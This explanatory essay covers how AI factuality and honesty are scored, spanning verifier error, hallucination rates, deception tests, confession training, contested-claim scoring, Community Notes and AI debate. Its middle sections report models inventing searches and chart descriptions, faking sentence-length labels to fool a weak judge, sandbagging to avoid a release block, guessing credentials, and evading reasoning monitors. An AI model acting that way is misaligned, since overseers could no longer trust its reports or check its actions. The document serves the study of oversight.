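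Even a tiny penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 (24 right minus 75 wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 (22 minus 26). The newer model ranks higher if the penalty is more than about 0.04 points.

If a verifier decides which answers are right, its errors move the threshold. Using the earlier notation, where the verifier passes true claims at rate *t* and false ones at rate *f*, answering pays when

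$$p > \frac{\frac{c}{1+c} - f}{t - f}$$

| Verifier | Threshold with *c* = 1 | Threshold with *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50% | 75% |
| *t* = 0.90, *f* = 0.10 | 50% | 81% |
| *t* = 0.80, *f* = 0.50 | 0% | 83% |
| *t* = 0.68, *f* = 0.03 | 72% | Never pays |

The third verifier is the lax one from the example about a senator's childhood. With a penalty of 1, it would reward the model for guessing about everything. The fourth uses the rough estimates for VeriScore on biographies. With a penalty of 3, even a claim that is certainly true loses points on average, because VeriScore rejects about a third of true claims. The model would do best to say nothing. A developer who wants a 75 percent threshold therefore has to measure the verifier's errors before choosing the penalty.

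A threshold determines when the model should answer but not how confident the answer should sound. If a model is 60 percent sure, answering is the right choice under a penalty of 1, but an unhedged answer conveys more certainty than the model has. To test stated confidence, researchers can collect many claims that the model gives as 80 percent likely and use a verifier to check whether about 80 percent of them are true. This test can provide fairly direct evidence about honesty, as long as the extraction program keeps the hedges. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could learn to hedge on certain kinds of question without drawing on its own certainty.

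### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis built a benchmark around this problem. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software engineering, which the model has to answer from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.

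The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent right and a net score of 67. This implies that it got about 12 percent wrong and that its hallucination rate was above 50 percent. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably knows far less than the other three, is third at 8 percent.

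Two invented models show how this can happen.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 5 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Declined | 8 | 87 |
| Net score | 68 | −3 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 8% |
| Attempted answers that are wrong | 13% | 62% |

Model B looks modest because it declines nearly every question, but its few answers are usually wrong. Model A is much more reliable, though it rarely declines the few questions it can't answer correctly. Neither rate shows how many of the wrong answers were guesses and how many were sincere false beliefs, which we would need to know to judge honesty.

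The hallucination rate is more informative when a model's knowledge barely changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 percent, compared with 92 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the newer model admitting ignorance more often.

OpenAI itself reported a hallucination rate of 2 percent for Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch announcement first gave the rate as 4.2 percent and that OpenAI changed it the same day. Both figures are compatible with the 51 percent. If a model answers 75 of 100 hard questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 51 percent by Artificial Analysis' definition, it gives wrong answers to about 13 of the 100. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI instead used "hallucination rate" for the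 share of all factual claims that contain an error, and most claims in an ordinary answer are easy to get right.

### What the model says about itself

Some statements can't be checked against any public source. If a model says that it ran a program's tests and they all passed, only a record of its actions can confirm this.

The GPT-5 card therefore has separate tests for factual errors and for deception, which OpenAI defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. To test for deception, OpenAI gave models tasks they could not complete. It disabled their browsing tools or removed the images from questions about charts, so it knew that any search a model reported or chart it described was invented.

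| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on SimpleQA | 54% | 55% |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 46% | 40% |
| Deceptive answers: coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers: broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers: missing images | 87% | 9% |

Gpt-5-thinking and o3 answered about the same number of SimpleQA questions correctly, but o3 was far more deceptive. On other tests, accuracy and honesty improved together. For example, gpt-5-thinking made far fewer factual errors than o3 on typical ChatGPT prompts. Factual errors and deception may therefore fall together, but a developer can't infer one from the other.

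Records of a model's actions can also serve as the reference source during training. Anthropic used an automated classifier to find training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59 percent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1. It flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Mythos 5.1 was thus more honest than Opus 4.6 about its own work, but it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, so we cannot assume that a model that is honest in one setting will be honest in another.

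Claims about reasoning are harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor this text for signs of deception. In a large sample of conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's monitor flagged about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of gpt-5-thinking's. In an internal test, it caught 84 percent of deceptive conversations, and 81 percent of its flags were correct. The 81 percent figure may not hold for ordinary conversations, because it depends on how common deception was in the test.

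Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what the reasoning contains. It could sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, but a lack of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence of honesty for Astra than for earlier models.

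### Training models to confess

Another approach is to ask the model what it did and reward it for an honest reply. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, a report in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

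A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. If a confession lowered the first reward, training would encourage the model to hide its misconduct.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the proportion of misbehaviour the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That proportion would be 22 percent if the model misbehaved in 20 percent of responses, but only 7 percent if it misbehaved in 60 percent.

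A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains why a model might not learn to cheat on the confession too. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking is more likely to be rewarded. A dishonest confession would also have a 50 percent chance of fooling its judge. But in an honest confession the model can describe how it cheated and point to the evidence, which should convince the judge more than half the time, so honesty is more likely to be rewarded even though the judge is fallible.

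The follow-up also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say outright that it had failed to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), in which the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it did so to avoid a score that would have blocked its release.

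Nearly all the missing confessions came from cases where the model misunderstood an instruction or didn't realise it had made a mistake. This makes confessions a useful complement to fact-checking. A verifier can find a false date even when the model sincerely believes it and so has nothing to confess. If the model invented the date, it knows this and might admit it, even if no source mentions the event.

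Confessions also have limits. Barak and colleagues note that a model may give honest answers only to the questions developers think to ask. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, although some of those tests measured subtle influences on an answer rather than misconduct. Statements about certainty should be especially hard to judge. If a model confesses that it was unsure about the effect of public debt, the judge has little evidence to confirm or reject this.

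### Learning what the checker accepts

A factuality reward depends on the verifier's verdict, not on what the model believes. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident that a treaty dates from 1921, but the verifier's main source gives 1922. During training, answers with 1922 get a higher reward, so the model gives that date more often. It may come to believe the new date, which would leave it honest but possibly wrong. Or it may keep its old belief and learn to give 1922 anyway, which would make it dishonest.

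OpenAI acknowledges the second possibility in the GPT-5 card, warning that models may learn to sound overconfident or trick fallible graders even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because a successful trick earns a high reward.

The confession experiment provides direct evidence of such tricks. OpenAI deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting, and asked the model for text in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. To satisfy the judge, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length, making false statements about its own text. Accuracy rose according to this judge but fell according to a stronger evaluator.

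The same weak judge also scored the confessions, which became more accurate during training and by the end reported nearly every failure. This shows that the model could identify the false labels as failures, so it had learned, at least in part, to give answers the judge accepted. The result also supports Barak and colleagues' theory, but in a favourable case. Once a confession points to a sentence with the wrong length, even a poor judge only has to check the length of one sentence, and few factual disputes are that simple.

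Training can reward unintended behaviour outside such experiments too. Anthropic found that some of its computer tasks gave Mythos 5.1 a login screen but no password, and that models could succeed by guessing common credentials. In a later test without this flaw, every Claude model in commercial use tried to guess credentials in every run. Anthropic concluded that about half of its computer-use environments encouraged cheating or made it possible, and excluded them from future training until it could fix them.

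Models also reason about graders that nobody has mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, a majority of Mythos 5.1's long coding episodes contained such reasoning, while the rate was about 5 percent in training on alignment and on being helpful, honest and harmless. The rates hardly rose during training, which is some evidence that more training doesn't necessarily make a model more preoccupied with its grader. OpenAI distinguishes thinking about how a grader will score an answer from acting on that thought in a way that undermines the result. Only the second is a clear problem, since a model may think about the grader and still do the task properly.

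Reinforcement learning can also make models more honest when the developer knows the truth. To reduce deception in GPT-5, OpenAI trained it on partly or wholly impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. It was hard for the model to earn the reward dishonestly because OpenAI had created the obstacles itself.

None of these experiments rewarded a model with a fact-checker's verdicts and then tested whether it believed what it had learned to say. A researcher could do this by training a model with a verifier with a known bias, then comparing, as MASK does, its ordinary answers with its answers to neutral questions. If the neutral answers also changed, the model might have changed its belief, or it might have learned to give the rewarded answer everywhere. To help tell which had happened, the researcher could set tasks that depend on the fact without asking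 for it, such as working out how many years passed between the treaty and a later war.

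## How to score contested claims, and who should settle them

A developer who relies on a verifier has to decide what the verifier should do when informed people disagree. For example, suppose it is checking the claim that high public debt slows economic growth, and that 60% of economists who have studied the question agree with the claim and 40% disagree.

### Five scoring rules

The simplest scoring rule requires the verifier to call each claim true or false. If the verifier sides with the majority of economists, a model scores 1 for writing that debt slows growth and 0 for writing that it doesn't, so it learns to state the majority view as fact. Having a different economist judge each answer wouldn't help, because the majority view would still score higher on average. A model can exploit this rule just by learning which side the verifier takes on each topic.

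A second rule, used in NewsBench, counts a claim as true unless evidence clearly contradicts it. Both answers about debt then earn 1, so the verifier no longer pushes the model towards either side. But the reward also doesn't stop the model from telling one user that debt slows growth and another that it doesn't. It may well learn to do this if another part of its training rewards pleasing users. The model can also raise its score by padding its answers with contested claims. An answer with 8 true claims out of 10 scores 80 percent, and adding ten contested claims raises this to 90 percent (18 out of 20). This matters less in NewsBench, which uses the rule to evaluate models, not to train them.

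The developer could instead leave contested claims out of the score. The padded answer would stay at 80 percent, but the model would learn nothing about how to handle debt, and it could get a perfect score while being one-sided on every political dispute. The model could also raise its score by making its errors look like disputes. If the verifier classed the two false claims as contested, the score would rise to 100 percent (8 out of 8). Publishing the number of excluded claims would at least make this easier to notice.

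A fourth rule scores the answer against the spread of expert judgements. The model states the share of experts, *q*, who would accept the claim. The developer then asks a randomly chosen expert and deducts the squared error from 1, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. If the real share is *s*, the average score is

$$1 - s(1-s) - (q-s)^2$$

This is highest when *q* equals *s*, so the model does best by giving the real share.

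| Share the model states | Score if 60% of experts agree | Score if 98% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 98% | 0.62 | 0.98 |

The developer doesn't have to sort claims into settled and contested beforehand, because the same formula penalises both false certainty about the debt claim and false doubt about a settled fact. However, a model could answer "50 percent" whenever a question sounds controversial and lose only 0.01 on the debt claim. The rule also rewards predicting what experts think, even when they are wrong, so a model that had found a flaw in the majority's evidence would score highest by ignoring it. To keep the model honest, the developer should have it word the answer as a statement about economists and let it report a different view of its own.

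The last rule rewards an accurate report of who holds which position and why. A good answer might explain that some economists expect heavy government borrowing to crowd out private investment, while others think slow growth causes the debt. A verifier can check these statements because what economists have argued is a matter of fact. The model would learn to describe the dispute, but its description could still be slanted. It could give a fringe view as much space as a common one, or represent one side with a weak argument. A verifier would mark each sentence as supported as long as some economist had made the argument. The developer would therefore also need to check for missing arguments, which verifiers do poorly.

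For training, combining the last two rules seems best, because the expert shares make it harder to inflate a fringe view and the reasons make the answer useful. Shares are expensive to collect, so for an evaluation without them, a reasonable second choice is to leave out contested claims and report how many there were.

### Adjudicators and balanced panels

Someone still has to supply the verdicts or expert opinions. In NewsBench, a senior expert settles disagreements between specialists. This works well if one specialist has overlooked something the senior expert can point out. For the debt claim, the verdict would depend on who the senior expert was. A randomly chosen economist would take the minority side 40 percent of the time. A random panel of five, deciding by majority vote, would do so 32 percent of the time, and a panel of 25 about 15 percent. A larger panel gives a more stable verdict,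 but the developer should still keep the vote count to show how many experts disagree.

A politically balanced panel has equal numbers from each side, which protects against a bias shared by one party and makes the result easier for both to accept. In the study of news sites shared during the 2020 US election, such panels led to the same overall result as professional fact-checkers. But party may be the wrong thing to balance. Economists can disagree about debt for reasons unrelated to party, and the parties can disagree about a question that specialists consider settled. If a panel then split its verdict evenly, that might reflect only how the organisers chose its members. Wilde and colleagues instead try to vary the professional and intellectual backgrounds of the experts in each subject.

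### Notes that both sides accept

To find notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, the Community Notes software on X predicts how helpful rater *u* will find note *n* with a formula of this kind:

$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

μ is the average rating, and i_u is how generous the rater usually is. f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is how much the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. The software infers all these numbers from the ratings. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that f_u closely follows politics, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning ones.

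Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. One group has a viewpoint number of −1 and the other has +1, and the baseline (μ + i_u) is 0.5.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 100% | 75% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 20% | 65% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 84% | 73% |
| Partisan appeal (f_n) | −0.40 | −0.05 |
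| Helpfulness score (i_n) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but Note B gets the higher score because its support depends less on politics. X displays a note only if its score passes a threshold. The software also pulls every score towards zero, which mainly affects notes with few ratings.

A note declaring either side right on a post about debt would probably divide the raters. A note reporting that economists disagree would have a better chance of being displayed, but the most likely result is no note. This is a sensible form of abstention, except that readers can't tell whether a post without a note is true, contested, or false but overlooked. Wack and Warren found that only 3.3 percent of the posts that users had asked Grok about carried a displayed note, and 84.4 percent had not received even a proposed one. X also never displays notes that confirm a post, although contributors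 had written 2,981 of them about the posts in the study.

Two checks suggest that the notes raters accept are usually accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 97 percent of examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Zhang and colleagues had three trained people label 500 posts on which volunteers had disagreed. The label chosen by a majority of the three matched the label derived from the rating system in 94.2 percent of cases. Neither check shows how the system handles questions on which experts disagree.

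### AI-written notes in the field

X has allowed AI systems to propose notes since September 2025, but human raters still decide which notes X displays. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker ran an AI writer that searched for evidence with Grok and drafted notes with GPT-5-mini. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts.

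The AI notes did at least as well as the human ones with each political group, but their advantage was uneven. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

X displayed 13.1 percent of the AI notes and 18.0 percent of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute the gap mainly to timing. Their AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

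The raters' reasons suggest what was better about the AI notes. Raters praised them for good sources more often than the human notes (58 percent compared with 51 percent), and critics less often called them biased or argumentative. But critics marked the two kinds of note "incorrect" about equally often (24 and 23 percent). Critics were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had mistaken a joke or an opinion for a factual claim.

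The AI writer that proposes the most Community Notes belongs to the company that runs the program. Miller and colleagues, who work on the system, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that raters found helpful enough to display. One of its models learned from notes that people had found helpful. Other models predict which posts can earn a helpful note, reject weak drafts, and delete notes with poor early ratings.

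This is probably the closest existing example of a model trained on agreement across political lines. It saves the volunteers time, since the writer's notes used only 22 percent of all ratings. But Miller and colleagues measure success by ratings, speed and views, so their results don't show whether the notes are more accurate than human ones. Disputed posts, such as those about debt, are also unlikely to earn a note that both sides like, so the writer, which predicts which posts will earn one, should learn to skip them.

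The rating rule limits what X displays, but people can still share drafts that raters haven't approved. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an AI-written draft wrongly stated that an MSNBC video of an October 2025 protest was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote a post based on it, which he later deleted.

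Volunteers can now improve some drafts as well as vote on them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, then revises it using contributors' ratings and suggestions. If the claim is contested, one side could add an argument that the first draft left out.

### Debate before a judge

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The hope is that a false position is harder to defend when an opponent can point out its weaknesses. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 and 68 human judges. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of those views.

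Each judge first called a claim true or false. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued over it for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one before deciding again. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
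|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate did better overall, but its 4.7-point advantage among skeptical judges could be due to chance. Relying on a single persuasive adviser can also be risky. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

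These claims were controversial among the public, but each had a true or false label that experts had checked against scientific articles. The experiment therefore shows that debate can move people towards an answer experts already have. It can't show whether debate helps when experts disagree, because judges can't be scored without an agreed answer. In a debate about public debt, for example, the judge's choice might mainly show which model argued better.

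Later results are less encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The accuracy of human judges who heard the debates rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while judges who heard a single adviser did not improve. But there were only two possible answers, so 57.6 percent is only slightly better than chance. The judges started below chance partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

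Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. These mixed results are a reason for caution about replacing human judges with cheaper models.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. A weighted vote, in which some judges' votes counted for more, raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion was riskier because, in groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. The pattern reversed in diverse groups. These results support using mixed panels and recording each person's verdict before discussion.

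Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then altered one side's presentation, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. Among 369 participants, these changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether it was right or wrong. The study used only alterations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a model to win debates would reward it for finding such tricks.

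*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a judge can check. In a dispute about public debt, one such point is whether growth slowed before or after the debt rose. Checking it might not settle the dispute, but it would show the judge where the two sides disagree. A good answer should also tell the user this.

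### What the companies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own standards for political questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults:

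- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on political bias than their predecessors, o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). Charged liberal questions biased answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics.

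Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to paired requests, such as one from each side of the US healthcare debate. A pair passes as even-handed if both answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. On 1,350 pairs, the scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 percent for Grok 4, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4.

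Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85 percent agreement between human raters in a similar test. This makes it less likely that Claude simply favored its own answers, though both models could miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

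Both evaluations measure how a model treats each side, so two equally thorough but false answers could pass Anthropic's test. Both companies treat accuracy as a separate goal, and the NewsBench results from May 2026 support separating accuracy from neutrality. ChatGPT had the best factual record of the four chatbots, but only 75 percent of its answers passed as neutral, compared with 83 percent for Gemini, 82 percent for Claude and 70 percent for Grok.

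OpenAI and Anthropic published their evaluations in autumn 2025 and have since released several newer models, so the scores are out of date. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and OpenAI expects balanced coverage only where there are several legitimate viewpoints. Neither company explains how to decide which topics qualify, which is the hardest decision in applying these standards.

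### What the US government requires

Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 set two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply them. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to slant answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

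The memorandum has been in force since March 11, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. It expires on December 11, 2027, unless the office's director extends it. Agencies have been turning it into purchasing rules. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on including the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Defense Department sent guidance to its purchasing officials in October.

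The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, met more resistance. By August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had raised major concerns about a draft contract clause, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued its policy at the start of October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The contract language took effect on October 19 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

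The truth-seeking principle describes much the same behaviour as the fifth scoring rule, since a model that reports a real dispute accurately is acknowledging contradictory information. The difficulty is in choosing who decides which information is "reliable" and which judgements are "dogmas". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) points out that companies could risk their contracts if their models seem to break the rules. A vendor might therefore adjust its model's answers to suit whichever administration is in power. Published test questions and an independent panel of judges would reduce this risk.

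### False balance and premature verdicts

The main objection to neutral treatment is that it can make settled facts look disputed. Suppose a user asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism, and a model replies that some researchers have reported a link while others have found none. Both parts are true, so a verifier would support them. But the user may conclude that the evidence is about evenly divided, when it is overwhelmingly against a link.

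Defenders of neutrality can reply that their standards require balance only for open questions. NewsBench's experts, for example, expect a model to correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and to present several sides when the question is about values. This is a good reply as long as someone sorts the questions correctly. Even questions on the same topic have to be sorted individually, because "Did the national debt rise last year?" has a factual answer, while "Is the debt too high?" depends partly on values.

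Developers also have a commercial reason to favour balance. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious topics, and users trusted models more when they were prompted to be more neutral. Trust is useful evidence about tone, but someone who doesn't know that a question is settled can't tell a fair answer from a falsely balanced one.

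The opposite objection is that a verifier can treat an unresolved dispute as settled. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave a Pants on Fire rating to a virologist's claim that the coronavirus was made in a laboratory. It withdrew the article in May 2021 because scientists' earlier assurances that the virus was not engineered had become more widely disputed. A model trained on the original rating would have learned to dismiss the claim with more certainty than the evidence allowed. Verifiers such as CoVer, which treat a tie as a refutation, are prone to the same mistake.

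Most claims that experts firmly reject stay rejected, but fact-checkers have to work with the evidence available at the time. That is a reason to date each verdict, recheck it when new evidence appears, and use "not enough evidence" more readily while a question is new.

Scoring against expert shares measures both mistakes on the same scale. In the earlier table, an answer that gives a settled fact a share of 50 percent scores 0.23 points below the best answer, while one that treats the debt claim as settled scores 0.14 below. The developer can change these penalties if one mistake would do more harm, for example in medical advice.

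### Contested or merely denied

A claim is contested only if informed judges disagree about it. Millions of people can deny a well-established fact, and specialists can disagree about a technical question without the public noticing. By this test, most of the COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues used were denied rather than contested.

Sources can also disagree when there is no real dispute. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who spread misinformation on social media often imitate authoritative sources, and that false stories can circulate faster than corrections. A verifier that counts pages on each side could mistake a misinformation campaign for a real dispute. Besides discounting copies, it should check whether any of the dissenting pages comes from someone with relevant expertise.

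The arguments people make against a claim also help distinguish real disagreement from mere denial. Economists who doubt that debt slows growth can accept their opponents' figures, argue that slow growth caused the debt, and describe data that would count against their own view. Someone who merely denies a claim more often ignores the strongest evidence for it or repeats an objection that others have already answered. This test is imperfect because a skilled propagandist can imitate a careful argument and a correct dissenter can argue badly.

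A developer can measure expert disagreement directly by polling experts, but two or three are too few. If the profession is split 60 to 40, three experts chosen at random will still be unanimous 28 percent of the time, while twenty will almost never be unanimous. If 98 percent of the profession agrees, twenty experts will be unanimous about two thirds of the time and will rarely include more than one or two dissenters. A panel of twenty can separate most settled claims from evenly contested ones, provided the experts answer independently.

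The choice of experts can still decide the result. The developer will find no contested claims if it counts only people who accept the prevailing view as competent, and will find nearly every claim contested if it counts anyone with a title. The fairest method is to set the qualifications before asking experts about the claim, based on published work or professional experience in that exact field, and to publish both the criteria and the vote.
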